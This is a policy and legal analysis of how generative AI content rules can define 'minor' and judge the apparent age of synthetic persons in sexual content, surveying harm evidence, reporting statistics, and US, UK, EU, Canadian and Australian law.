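# Defining "minor" and judging apparent age in generative AI content rules

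## What a rule on sexual content and minors has to settle

Companies that run generative AI systems, which produce text, images, video and sound on request, commonly forbid sexual content about minors, usually including invented ones. OpenAI, for example, prohibits "sexualizing anyone under 18 years old" in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), and applies this to fictional stories and roleplay. The most serious material such bans cover is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which the child-protection organisation Thorn defines in *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) as a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a minor. CSAM made or altered with a generative model is called AI-generated CSAM.

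Suppose a user asks an image generator for sexual content about a fictional 19-year-old. The service allows sexual content about adults, but the person in the resulting picture looks younger than 19. Defining a minor as anyone "under 18" does not settle whether the rule forbids the picture. A real person's age depends on a date of birth, which someone could in principle look up. The generated person has no date of birth, and nothing outside the user's request makes the stated age true or false.

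### Kinds of age

*Actual age* is a real person's age, counted from their date of birth. *Declared age* is the age stated in a prompt, caption, story or character profile. *Apparent age* is how old observers would judge the person shown to be, and *depicted traits* are the features of body, face, dress, setting, behaviour or description that suggest an age to them. A *synthetic person* is a generated figure that corresponds to no real individual, and so has no actual age. In the example, the declared age is 19, the apparent age is lower, and there is no actual age.

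A rule therefore needs an *operative criterion*, the fact that decides whether it applies. Without one, nobody can count the rule's mistakes. An age rule can err by letting through a minor (a missed minor) or by refusing an adult (a wrongly flagged adult), and for a photograph of a real person, the birth date shows which has happened. A synthetic person has no birth date, so the same picture can be a missed minor under one criterion and a correctly passed adult under another.

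Professional reviewers of this material already work from apparent age. The *2025 CyberTipline Report* from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of child exploitation, describes how analysts label files with an "estimated age range". The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK hotline that finds such material and works to have it removed, sorts even synthetic figures into age bands. In IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, covering 2025, the largest band was 7 to 10, with 44% of the images. Most of the figures the hotline counts therefore look well under 18, and the 19-year-old in the example is a border case. But the hotline records as criminal only what its analysts judge to show a child, so figures near the border are presumably under-represented in its count.

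### Majority and consent

The threshold of 18 comes from the law on childhood in general. *Age of majority*, from the European Union's rights agency (FRA), quotes the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which defines children as "human beings below the age of eighteen years". The related age of majority is the age at which a person ordinarily gains full legal capacity, though in some EU states a child who marries or becomes a parent gains it earlier.

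The age of sexual consent is separate from the age at which a person stops being a minor, and it is often lower. In Luxembourg, a minor is a person under 18 but the age of consent is 16, with a close-in-age exception for some younger teenagers, according to Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Luxembourg*. The two ages are confused often enough that an international terminology guide lists "age of sexual consent" among the terms that need special attention, as INHOPE's *What are the Luxembourg Guidelines?* explains.

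The age of consent is the wrong threshold for depictions because it determines whether a young person can lawfully agree to a sexual act with someone else. An image outlasts the act, and strangers can copy it without limit. A 16-year-old who may lawfully have sex is still a minor, and her consent to the act does not make a sexual image of her an image of an adult. When the person depicted is synthetic, there is no act and nobody to consent. A company that lowered its threshold to 16 for users in a country with that age of consent would be applying a rule about sexual acts to a product that only generates depictions.

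In this report "minor" means a person under 18 unless a named law sets another age. Thorn warns that the definition varies with jurisdiction.

### What the rule is meant to protect

The *protective intent* of an age rule, as distinct from its wording, is the harm to children it exists to prevent. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) sets out seven categories of harm, including extortion, abuse between peers and a commercial market. The most important question for defining a minor is whether a harm requires a real child in or behind the image.

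Some models were trained on records of real child sexual abuse. A 2023 investigation by David Thiel found links to CSAM in LAION-5B, a widely used set of five billion captioned images, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues note that early versions of the image model Stable Diffusion were trained on data that included at least some illegal material. No check on a later request can undo the harm to the real children in that material, whatever age the check assigns to the figure in the output.

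Harm from the use of a child's likeness also requires a real child, and the evidence for it is strong. NCMEC counts more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated CSAM. Its annual report gives this as the total since 2023, while its *Generative AI (GAI)* page gives it as the total for 2024 and 2025 alone. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) cites a study by UNICEF, ECPAT and INTERPOL across 11 countries, which put the number of children who said that someone had turned their images into sexual deepfakes in the past year at 1.2 million or more. In the UK, children made 420 reports of faked or manipulated sexual images of themselves in the first half of 2026, against 397 in all of 2025, though CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that some of these may not involve AI. Because each of these children has a birth date, a rule that says "under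 18" works as written.

Survivors of past abuse suffer again when offenders use their images to make new ones. IWF has documented freely downloadable models that offenders trained on images of one known victim, who is now in her twenties. This practice is well documented, but its psychological effect is less certain. The survey figures that IWF cites, such as the nearly 70% of survivors who live in constant fear of being recognized, come from a Canadian study of people whose abuse had been photographed or filmed. That study was published in 2017, years before the current AI tools. Ó Ciardha and colleagues think the known harms will almost certainly persist, but leave open whether synthetic material produces a distinct pattern of trauma. Adult survivors also complicate the wording of a rule, because they are now over 18 but the images show them as children.

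Investigators lose time to synthetic material because they must work out whether an image shows a child who needs rescue. This delays other children's cases, so the material causes harm even when it depicts no real child. Professional accounts of this burden are consistent, but they don't measure the hours lost. The best available figures are indirect. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff classed more than 158,000 reported files as AI-generated, while the companies that sent in reports had marked just over 11,000, so the sorting falls largely on NCMEC.

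The evidence is weakest for normalisation, the claim that synthetic material makes sexual interest in children seem acceptable and leads some users to commit contact offences. IWF cites a 2021 survey by the Finnish group Protect Children in which 37% of 5,171 respondents said they had sought contact with children after viewing CSAM. The survey covered CSAM in general, and such answers cannot establish whether the material caused the conduct or an existing interest caused both. Ó Ciardha and colleagues also report contrary evidence from population studies, in which wider access to pornography, including CSAM, accompanied lower rates of sexual offending. They consider this evidence hard to interpret because it comes from natural rather than controlled experiments.

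This unevenness contributes to the main argument against treating synthetic persons as minors. The philosophers Ole Martin Moen and Aksel Braanen Sterri argued in 2018, before the current generation of image models, that sexual material involving no real child may not be inherently harmful and might in some cases replace real offending. Ó Ciardha and colleagues reply that AI material involves real children through training data and likenesses, and that the claim of harmlessness would need extraordinary evidence. They do not rule out research into tightly controlled material made without using any depiction of a real child.

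In the purest case philosophers consider, an invented figure from a model with clean training data, the only remaining reasons for a ban are the burden on investigators and the disputed risk of normalisation. That is a weaker basis than the full list of reasons suggests. The better reason for covering synthetic persons, it seems to me, is that neither a reviewer nor a filter can reliably tell whether a face is invented or belongs to a real child. A rule that required proof of a real child would therefore miss many real children, and this is true however the dispute over normalisation ends.

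### How much material there is

NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, of which 1.5 million had some link to generative AI. More than 1.1 million of those came from Amazon's AI services, which had detected potential CSAM in training datasets but supplied no information that could lead to an offender or a victim. Of the remaining 400,000 or so, more than 145,000 concerned users who applied AI to an existing abuse file without a text prompt, over 30,000 concerned attempts that combined an uploaded file with a prompt, and over 7,000 concerned generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM. For another 200,000, NCMEC could not determine how AI was involved.

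So in most of the reports that show what users did, the user started with a file rather than an invented person. Detection methods may partly explain this, because companies can match uploads against lists of known material but have no such list for new images.

IWF's counts are far smaller because its analysts assess each item. They confirmed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443 in a year, but the combined total grew by 14%, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). If IWF counted both years the same way, the number of still images must have fallen while offenders moved to video. It has since risen again. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that IWF counted 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole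 of 2025.

AI-generated items made up about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that IWF recorded in 2025, and closer to 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos in its *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025*. These are minimum figures because IWF analysts record an item as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates it. As AI-generated images become more realistic, more of them will be mistaken for photographs.

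### The circularity problem

Many definitions rely on appearance because there is no birth date to check. Child Safety in Europe describes CSAM as depicting "a child or person appearing to be a child". This wording also covers a 19-year-old who looks like a child, which suits the definition's protective purpose, because an investigator who finds the image can see the face but not the prompt.

As a definition, though, "appears to be a minor" is circular. Under it, a synthetic person counts as a minor if an observer would call them one, so the observer must already know how to apply the word that the definition was supposed to explain.

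A real person is a minor if their actual age is under 18, and a birth certificate can show how far an observer's guess is from that age. A synthetic person has no actual age, so a guess can't be right or wrong in the same sense. If one reviewer judges a figure to be 17 and another judges it to be 20, no record can settle the disagreement. Training a classifier on their labels doesn't help, because the classifier learns to reproduce their judgments, and its agreement with them shows consistency rather than accuracy.

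The wording leaves open whose impression of age counts, how many observers must share it and how sure they must be. These questions matter for figures who appear to be in their late teens or early twenties, but not for one whom every observer would place at eight. Courts can settle them case by case under their own legal tests, but a filter that handles millions of requests needs the answers in advance.

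Using declared age avoids this circularity. Anyone can check whether a request contains the number 19, and two checkers will always agree. But the number doesn't change the picture, so it doesn't make the investigator's task easier or help the child whose face the picture might resemble. Other ways to avoid the circularity still consider appearance, such as anchoring the guess to real people of known age or listing the traits that count, but they have their own drawbacks.

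### Where a rule can act

A company can apply its rule at several points, and the evidence about age differs at each. Thorn recommends starting with the training data. It advises removing abuse material and, for openly released models, keeping depictions of children apart from adult sexual content, because a model can combine ideas it learned separately. Most of the people in those pictures are real, but datasets seldom record their ages, so whoever filters the data has to judge by appearance.

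A filter that checks the request can use the declared age, the rest of the wording and any photograph the user uploads. The example declares an age of 19, so it passes a filter that looks only for a number below 18. A filter that checks the output can use the apparent age in a finished picture or the traits described in a finished text. The mismatch between the declared age and the figure's looks first becomes visible at this stage.

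People who review content after it is generated can draw on the most evidence, because they can compare the request with the result and look at the account's other activity. OpenAI bans users who try to generate CSAM and reports them to NCMEC, but its human experts review content only when a classifier has flagged it. If the classifier accepts the declared age of 19, no reviewer sees the case. A company can't see the requests or outputs of a model that users run on their own machines, so its definition of a minor can affect such a model mainly through the training data.

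## Find the legal minimum in the United States

A company's content rule must forbid at least what the criminal law forbids, and it may forbid more. In the United States that minimum is low for synthetic persons. The First Amendment's guarantee of free speech limits what Congress and the states may punish, and the Supreme Court has tied much of their power over sexual images of minors to the harm that real children suffer. Congress has tried three ways of linking a picture to a minor: the picture "is" of a minor, "appears to be" of a minor, or "is indistinguishable from" a picture of a minor. The wording determines how much of the law applies to a figure with no birth date.

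### Two grounds for a ban

American governments can ban obscene material regardless of whom it depicts. Under the test from *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to a prurient interest, if it depicts or describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if the work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Prosecutors don't have to show that an obscene work harmed anyone. A legislature may ban it merely to protect "the social interest in order and morality", according to the Congressional Research Service report *Freedom of Speech and Press*.

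Sexual images of real children form a separate category, which governments can ban even when the images aren't obscene. The Supreme Court created it in *New York v. Ferber* (1982), reasoning that making such images involves abusing a child and circulating them prolongs the harm. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the text of an appeals court opinion, recounts how the Court extended this reasoning in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) to let states punish people for keeping such images at home. Before 1996, the federal definition of "child pornography", the term that statutes still use for CSAM, covered only images made with actual minors, so the test was the person's actual age.

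### Congress adds "appears to be"

Computer graphics made that definition look too narrow. The Congressional Research Service's *Child Pornography* explains that Congress extended it in the Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 to pictures of what appears to be a minor, even if no actual minor was used to make them. Congress also added edited pictures of identifiable real minors and pictures promoted or described in a way that "conveys the impression" that they show a minor. The "appears to be" clause made apparent age sufficient, while the "conveys the impression" clause worked more like declared age because it depended on how a seller described the picture.

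The "appears to be" clause also covered adult actors who look young. Congress let producers and distributors avoid conviction by proving that everyone used in making the picture was an adult and that they had not promoted it as showing minors (Congressional Research Service, 2003). Defendants charged only with possession could not use this defence. It was also poorly suited to computer-generated figures, because the producer had no actor whose age he could prove.

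### The Supreme Court rejects the phrase

A trade association for the adult-entertainment industry sued, and in April 2002 the Supreme Court struck down both clauses as overbroad, meaning that they punished a substantial amount of lawful speech along with the speech that the government may punish. The official summary in *Ashcroft, Attorney General, et al. v. Free Speech Coalition et al* (2002) gives the Court's reasons.

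The "appears to be" clause covered pictures that were neither obscene nor made with a real child, so neither ground for a ban applied. Obscenity law requires courts to judge a work as a whole, but under the 1996 Act a single explicit scene could bring severe punishment regardless of the film's merit. The justices noted that teenage sexuality has been a theme of art and literature for centuries, and that acclaimed films had explored it without child actors. They also thought that a sexual picture of people who appear to be 17 would not always violate community standards.

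The government defended the clause with four arguments about indirect harm, and the Court rejected each of them, as Law.co records. The government argued first that offenders could use synthetic images to groom children, and the Court answered that the government can't ban speech fit for adults just because children might get hold of it. The government also claimed that such images encourage offenders, but it had shown "no more than a remote connection" to actual abuse. Its third argument was that synthetic images sustain the market for real ones. The Court thought the opposite more plausible, since few producers would risk prosecution for abusing children if a computer could replace them. Finally, the government warned that synthetic images would make real abuse harder to prove, and the Court replied that the government could not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech. The difficulty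 of proof is still a good reason for a company to refuse both kinds of image.

In *Free Speech Coalition*, the Court based its ruling on overbreadth, though the challengers had also complained that the clauses were vague. The ruling therefore leaves open whether people can judge age from a picture well enough for apparent age to be a workable criterion. Under the ruling, a criminal ban needs something more than apparent age, such as obscenity or a real child.

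### "Indistinguishable" and the ordinary person

The House passed a first replacement bill ten weeks after the ruling. The law that eventually resulted, the PROTECT Act of 2003, deleted the "conveys the impression" clause and rewrote the "appears to be" clause. The current wording, in section 2256 of title 18 of the U.S. Code (*Definitions for chapter*), covers digital and computer-made pictures of sexually explicit conduct if the picture "is, or is indistinguishable from, that of a minor". The section defines a minor as anyone under 18.

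Congress also specified that an image counts as indistinguishable if "an ordinary person viewing the depiction would conclude" that it shows "an actual minor". The ordinary person has to conclude both that the figure is under 18 and that the figure is real. The definition therefore leaves out a photorealistic figure who looks 25. It also leaves out a drawing of a young child, both because the drawing doesn't look real and because Congress separately excluded drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings.

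A prompt that declares a generated figure to be 19 offers little protection if the figure looks younger, because the ordinary person views the picture and not the prompt. But the viewer must *conclude* that the figure is a minor, which is a higher standard than suspecting it. Congress did not specify how many ordinary people must agree, and at trial the judge or jury has to stand in for them.

The "indistinguishable" clause may also have less force than its wording suggests. In 2002 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that synthetic material is "virtually indistinguishable" from the material that *Ferber* lets governments ban, and Congress then based its new definition on the same phrase. The appeals court opinion that Law.co reproduces says the 2002 ruling bars governments from criminalising material that involves no actual child and isn't obscene. If that summary is right, prosecutors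 could not use the clause against a purely synthetic image unless it was also obscene.

A seller's claims about a picture can still matter. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court upheld a narrower ban on offering or requesting such material because the First Amendment doesn't protect offers to engage in illegal transactions.

### Obscene pictures of children who don't exist

Congress also created an obscenity offence in the PROTECT Act. Section 1466A, the U.S. Code's *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*, covers "a visual depiction of any kind, including a drawing, cartoon, sculpture, or painting" that is obscene and depicts a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. Prosecutors need not prove "that the minor depicted actually exist". A drawing that falls outside the "indistinguishable" clause can therefore still be criminal under section 1466A.

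An alternative version of the same offence still covers an image that "is, or appears to be, of a minor" engaged in any of a shorter list of sexual acts, if the work lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Lack of value is only one of the three parts of the *Miller* test, so this version could cover works that a court wouldn't find obscene. It is therefore more open to the objection that succeeded in *Free Speech Coalition*.

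Section 1466A is less precise about age than section 2256. Congress imported section 2256's definition of "sexually explicit conduct" but not its definition of "minor", which applies only within its own chapter, and section 1466A is in another. Courts would probably use 18 anyway. Congress also did not specify who judges a figure's age. The average person in the *Miller* test judges whether a work appeals to a prurient interest, but has no stated role in deciding age. The federal statute that matters most for invented characters therefore has no age test beyond the word "minor", so defining a minor by appearance is again circular.

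### *United States v. Anderegg*

In August 2026, in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, a federal appeals court decided whether the government can use section 1466A against someone who keeps AI-generated images at home. Judge Lee's opinion (2026) sets out the government's allegations, which remain unproven. In October 2023 Meta reported to NCMEC that an Instagram user had sent what appeared to be AI-generated CSAM to a minor. Investigators traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man with a background in software, and allege that he used Stable Diffusion on his own laptop to make hundreds of photorealistic sexual images of young children. The government concedes that the images show no actual child. No one disputed the figures' ages, so the case doesn't test how the law treats figures who look close to 18.

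Prosecutors brought four charges: producing the images, distributing them, transferring them to a minor under 16, and possessing them. The district court dismissed the possession charge and kept the other three. On 25 August the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld that decision.

The possession charge failed because of *Stanley v. Georgia*, a 1969 case about obscene films that police found in a man's home. The Supreme Court held that a state has broad power over obscenity but can't punish a person merely for having it in his own home. The government argued that *Stanley* didn't apply because Anderegg had used interstate commerce by downloading the software and using a computer that had crossed state lines. In the full opinion, which Law.co reproduces, Lee agreed with the district court that the films in *Stanley*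 had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also argued that *Stanley* covered only obscene material about adults, but Lee found that the decision depended on where the material was, not on what it showed.

That left *Osborne*, which lets states punish home possession of images of real children. The government argued that protecting real children also justified a ban on obscene synthetic images. Lee replied that the Supreme Court had rejected the same justifications in 2002, and that a lower court must follow that ruling even when technology has changed. The 2002 ruling had left room for the government to show "a significantly stronger, more direct connection" between synthetic images and abuse, but the government only restated its old arguments.

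Lee found the research inconclusive. A 2021 study by the US Sentencing Commission found that 43.9% of possession offenders had engaged in aggravating conduct before or alongside their offence. But the Commission had reported in 2012 that most research did not suggest that viewing such material, without other risk factors, causes people to commit sex offences. The evidence on normalisation was weak, and stronger evidence might have allowed the charge to stand.

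*Stanley* did not remove the other three charges. The Supreme Court has refused to extend it to people who sell, give away, import or transport obscene material. Reason's *A Constitutionally Dubious California Bill Would Ban Possession of AI-Generated Child Pornography* reports that the Fourth Circuit took the same narrow view in 2008, when it rejected the appeal of a man who had received 20 obscene cartoons on a computer. In El Espectador's *Corte de EE. UU. avala guardar en casa imágenes de abuso infantil*, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University warns that the protection in *Anderegg* doesn't extend to producing the material, downloading it from someone else or taking it out of the home. The Seventh Circuit did not rule on the production charge. If that charge stands, the right to possess a home-made image will protect very few people, because a person who generates an image on his own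 laptop both produces and possesses it.

Lee also wrote a concurrence, which Judge Kolar joined, asking the Supreme Court for guidance in a suitable case. He recalled that Justices O'Connor and Thomas had foreseen in 2002 that technology might make it almost impossible to prove that an image shows a real child, and he noted that some experts think this has happened. He also raised an argument that the government had not made. Because training data has included real CSAM, demand for synthetic images might increase demand for real ones to train on, and the reasoning of *Osborne* could then apply. The record in Anderegg's case had too little evidence to decide this. If the Supreme Court accepted the argument, an image's legality might depend on how a developer trained the model, which viewers cannot determine from the image alone.

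The child-protection group PACT also objects, in *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally*, that such images depend on a model's training data, and it urges the Supreme Court to revisit the 2002 ruling. No petition for rehearing or Supreme Court review had surfaced by early October 2026, though only the courts' dockets can confirm that none was filed. Section 1466A remains in force because Anderegg challenged it only as prosecutors applied it to him.

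### State laws

By January 2026, 28 states had banned the creation of AI-generated CSAM, according to a count by MultiState, a government relations firm, reported in *How Maine is wading into the regulation of explicit AI-generated images* (Davis, 2026). State legislators have not settled on a common definition.

According to the Louisiana Legislature's official digest of *Act 892 (SB 42)* (2026), the law, in force since 1 August 2026, covers an AI-generated image that "to a reasonable person is virtually indistinguishable from a depiction of a child" under 17. This reasonable person resembles the ordinary person of federal law, but the federal observer must take the figure for an actual minor, whereas the Louisiana observer compares one depiction with another. Courts may or may not read the Louisiana test as covering less realistic pictures. A figure who looks exactly 17 is also a minor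 under federal law but not under Louisiana's, and it is hard to see how any observer could apply that difference to an invented face.

Another Louisiana law, the Louisiana Legislature's *Act 211 (SB 110)* (2026), took effect on the same day. It makes it a crime to use certain pictures with the intent to train a model to produce CSAM. The pictures may show a real person who was under 17 at the time, or a person who "appears to be under 17", so prosecutors can proceed without a birth date. The pictures may be innocent, because the crime depends on the intent, and this makes "appears to be" far less sweeping here than it was in the 1996 Act. A developer whose training data merely includes ordinary photographs of children would lack that intent.

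A Utah bill that passed the legislature without a dissenting vote creates a category of "apparent child sexual abuse material". Better Utah, which tracks state bills, describes the category as realistic AI-made depictions of minors, but labels its summary as AI-generated and not yet reviewed. "Apparent" here means that the material looks like a record of real abuse and doesn't refer to the figure's age. The bill separates this material from CSAM involving real children and puts obscene material in its own category. The governor signed the bill on 24 March 2026, but the tracker gives no effective date, so it doesn't establish whether the law is in force.

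Maine's bill LD 524 comes closest to the 1996 wording. It would extend the state's definition to AI-made images that "appear to depict" a minor. The Maine Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers called the bill "well-intentioned but dangerously overbroad" because it could apply to works that are neither obscene nor made by exploiting a child. Essentially the same argument won in *Free Speech Coalition*, and it is a strong one against the phrase on its own.

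The case that prompted the bill, however, involved photographs of real children at a soccer game. A man had used AI to alter them, and police could not charge him under state law. Davis reports that the defence lawyers read the 2002 ruling as protecting even manipulated images. That reading goes too far, because the Supreme Court expressly left aside the federal clause on edited pictures of real minors. A bill limited to recognisable children would have covered the soccer case and avoided most of the objection. In mid-January 2026, LD 524 had unanimous committee support but still awaited votes in both chambers, so it counts as a proposal unless later records show it became law.

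### Written text

Sections 2256 and 1466A both apply only to a "visual depiction", so a text-only story or roleplay chat about a minor falls outside both. Saylor Academy's course text *Freedom of Speech and the Press* likewise defines child pornography as material that "visually depicts" sexual conduct by children.

Text can still be illegal, because the *Miller* test applies to works that describe sexual conduct as well as works that depict it. A character's age is not part of the test, though a jury might find a sexual story about a child more offensive than one about an adult. A company that makes a text generator therefore has no definition of a minor to copy from US law, and must decide for itself whether a character's declared age or described traits should count.

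### What a developer can take from this law

A developer that serves the whole country should use 18 as its threshold, because federal law applies in Louisiana too. It should also expect a court to look at the picture before the age in the prompt. *Anderegg* does not protect a hosted service, because generating an image on its own servers and sending it to a user looks much more like producing and distributing than like keeping something at home. The only defence written into section 1466A is for people who possess fewer than three such depictions and promptly destroy or report them, which limits how a company can test its filters.

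The law is less helpful for borderline figures because the phrase "would conclude" doesn't specify a probability that an engineer can use as a threshold. Judging obscenity is even harder to automate, since it depends on the whole work and on community standards, and a filter can't identify the relevant community from one image.

Finally, the First Amendment binds governments, so overbreadth does not prevent a private company from adopting the "appears to be" test that Congress could not, or from applying it to drawings and stories as well. OpenAI's ban on sexualising anyone under 18, including fictional characters, already covers far more than a state could punish. A company can also reasonably accept more wrongly flagged adults than a criminal court could, because its rule usually leads to a refused request, whereas under the 1996 Act a picture of a young-looking adult could lead to prison.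 This reasoning is weaker when the company also reports the user to NCMEC, because a mistaken report may start an investigation of someone who broke no law. Subject to its legal duties to report, a company could use the broad test to refuse requests and report only cases closer to the statutory wording.

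## Find the legal minimum in countries that judge by appearance

The UK, the EU, Canada and Australia have laws against sexual images of people who merely look like minors or are presented as minors. All four use 18 as their main age line, but they differ on whose impression of age counts, whether the law covers drawings and written text, and whether proof that the person was an adult is a defence. Japan also uses 18, but its law centres on real children. In the US, the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on images of people who merely look like minors in 2002.

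### The UK's predominant-impression test

UK law has separate rules for photographs and for other pictures. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers indecent photographs and "pseudo-photographs" of children. Pseudo-photographs are images that appear to be photographs, however they were made, so they include photorealistic AI images. The test for a real photograph is whether the person shown was under 18, while a pseudo-photograph only has to give the impression that the person shown is under 18.

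Drawings, cartoons and other images that don't look like photographs fall under the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*, which makes it an offence in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to possess a "prohibited image of a child". The image must be pornographic, must be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and must have sexual content of a kind the Act lists. The maximum sentence is three years, and prosecutors need the Director of Public Prosecutions' consent to bring a case.

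Under section 65 of the 2009 Act, a court must treat an image as showing a child if it conveys the impression that the person shown is a child. The court must do the same if that is the "predominant impression", even though some of the physical characteristics shown are not a child's. This second rule matters for invented figures, which can combine features from different ages. If a figure's face and proportions suggest a child of ten, one adult feature doesn't take it outside the offence. The Act also expressly covers imaginary children, so it doesn't matter that the figure has no actual age.

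Parliament did not specify whose impression counts, so the magistrates or jury decide by looking at the picture. The impression must come from the image, and an age typed into a prompt has no stated role. Other images in a series can affect whether a picture counts as pornographic, because a scene may look different as part of a longer story. The Act has no similar provision for age.

The Act lists three defences: having a legitimate reason for possessing the image, not having seen it and having no cause to suspect what it was, and having received it without asking for it and not kept it for an unreasonable time. None of them concerns the age of a model or performer. Films with an official classification certificate are exempt, but clips that someone has extracted from them for sexual arousal are not.

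*Possession of prohibited images of children* (2013), a law journal article written three years after the offence came into force, argues that the offence was already too broad and that Parliament should narrow it.

### The Crime and Policing Act 2026

Parliament has since created several more offences in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, but the main ones were not yet in force on 25 August 2026, when the official text still marked all four offences described here as "prospective". The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April, and only certain provisions came into force on 29 June, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing for police forces by the law firm DWF. An order could have brought the four offences into force since 25 August.

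The offence most relevant to AI developers is in section 72, which makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator". This means anything made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, including a program or an online service. The maximum sentence is five years. The section uses the definitions of such images in the 1978 and 2009 Acts, including their impression tests. A person who adapts a model to produce childlike figures could therefore commit the offence even if every figure has a declared age of 19. A general-purpose model that someone misuses is less clearly "made or adapted" for that purpose.

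The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* presents this as one offence for the whole UK, but the Scottish version is narrower. It covers tools for making photographs and pseudo-photographs, but not tools for making the drawings that the 2009 Act bans in the rest of the UK.

Section 75 extends an existing ban on possessing guidance about child abuse to guidance about creating these images, so it applies to text. Section 77 sets a maximum sentence of ten years in prison for people who run, maintain or moderate an internet service intending to facilitate child sexual exploitation and abuse. A company would not commit this offence merely because its filter missed some cases, since the offence requires intention.

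Section 107's new age test covers realistic pornography in which a reasonable person would think that the participants are real and that at least one of them "is, or is pretending to be, under 16". The reasonable person considers the picture together with any accompanying sound or information, so a title or caption can count. The offence doesn't apply if it is "fanciful" that the person is really under 16. In the Lords, Baroness Bertin, who had campaigned for the change, described this as an exclusion for fanciful depictions with "unambiguously adult participants" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026).

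The threshold of 16 departs from the rest of UK image law. Baroness Levitt said for the government that online offences should mirror the underlying offline offences, where the age of consent is 16. The lower age makes some sense for a ban on adults simulating an act that would be a crime if it were real. But it would be a poor model for a company's rule on synthetic persons, because a generated figure who looks 17 can still be a child under the 1978 Act, even though section 107 doesn't cover it.

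### The EU's two tests

An EU directive requires member states to pass laws that meet a minimum standard, and they may go further. EUR-Lex's *Directive 2011/93/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) defines a child as anyone below 18 and requires states to ban four kinds of material. Two involve an actual child, the third is sexual material showing "any person appearing to be a child", and the fourth is "realistic images" of a child. Denmark did not take part in the directive and isn't bound by it.

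The directive doesn't specify to whom the person must appear to be a child, so national courts have to decide. Its definition is limited to visual depictions, which excludes written stories, and it covers drawings only if they are realistic.

Member states can narrow the ban in two ways. One is Article 5(7), which lets them exempt material showing a person who appears to be a child but "was in fact 18 years of age or older" when it was made. In a state that has adopted this exemption, a producer can rely on the person's birth certificate. The maker of a synthetic person can't use the exemption, because a synthetic person has no actual age.

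The other option, in Article 5(8), lets states exempt realistic images that a person makes and keeps solely for private use. It resembles the protection for home possession that an American appeals court recognised in *Anderegg*, but it applies only if there is no risk that the image will spread and its maker did not use any of the other three kinds of material to produce it. The second condition is hard to apply to generative AI because the directive, written in 2011, doesn't settle whether training a model on data that included real CSAM counts as using that material to produce each later image. If it does, whether an image qualifies for the exemption depends on training data that the user can't inspect.

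The European Commission has proposed a revised directive. EU Monitor's copy of the draft keeps "appearing to be a child" and widens "realistic images" to "realistic images, reproductions or representations". The draft also adds instructions, in any form, on how to commit abuse. Text would therefore fall within the definition for the first time, though sexual fiction would not. EUR-Lex still marked the 2011 directive as in force in early September 2026, but this doesn't show how far the negotiations have got, since it can stay in force after lawmakers agree on a new one.

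A 2024 directive on violence against women also requires states to punish the sharing of intimate or manipulated images without consent. *Overlapping offences, divergent logics* (Rigotti et al., 2025) points out that the 2024 directive may overlap with the 2011 directive when the person shown is a girl. The 2024 offence depends on consent, not on the victim's apparent age.

### Canada and "depicted as being"

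Of the laws discussed so far, Canada's covers the widest range of media. Section 163.1 of Justice Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985), in its current form, applies to any visual representation of explicit sexual activity that shows a person who "is or is depicted as being" under 18. It also covers written material and audio recordings. Making such material carries a prison sentence of one to 14 years.

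"Depicted as being" could refer to how old a person looks or how old the creator claims they are. The Supreme Court of Canada dealt with this in *R v Sharpe* (2001), in which a man charged with possession challenged the law as a violation of free expression. The Court held that "person" includes imaginary people and that the test of age is objective, based on whether a reasonable observer would perceive the person in the representation as under 18, regardless of what the creator or owner had in mind. Dress, setting and captions can therefore count as well as the body, because they all affect what the observer perceives.

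The Court upheld the law but created two exceptions. The first covers written or visual works that a person creates alone and keeps only for personal use. The second covers certain private recordings of lawful sexual activity. A picture from a commercial image generator fits the first exception poorly, because it isn't clear that the user created it alone, and the company has also handled it.

In Canada, the maker of a visual representation needs more than proof that the performer was an adult. A maker who is charged can rely on a belief that the performer was 18 or older only if they took "all reasonable steps" to check. If the performer was an adult, the maker must also have taken all reasonable steps to ensure that the picture did not depict them as under 18. A separate defence covers acts with a legitimate purpose related to justice, science, medicine, education or art, if they pose no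 undue risk of harm to minors.

Canada's Criminal Code covers writing, including fiction, that mainly describes sexual activity with a minor for a sexual purpose, but only if the activity "would be an offence under this Act". The general age of consent in Canada is 16, so many sexual acts between two 17-year-olds are not offences. A story about such an act can therefore fall outside the definition even though a picture of the same scene falls inside it.

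### Australia and "appears to be"

Australia's federal Criminal Code comes closest to the wording that failed in the United States. According to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Section 91FB Crimes Act 1900*, child abuse material includes material depicting a person, "or a representation of a person", who "is, or appears to be" under 18. For material that describes a person instead of depicting one, the test is whether the person "is, or is implied to be" under 18, so a written story can be illegal without stating anyone's age.

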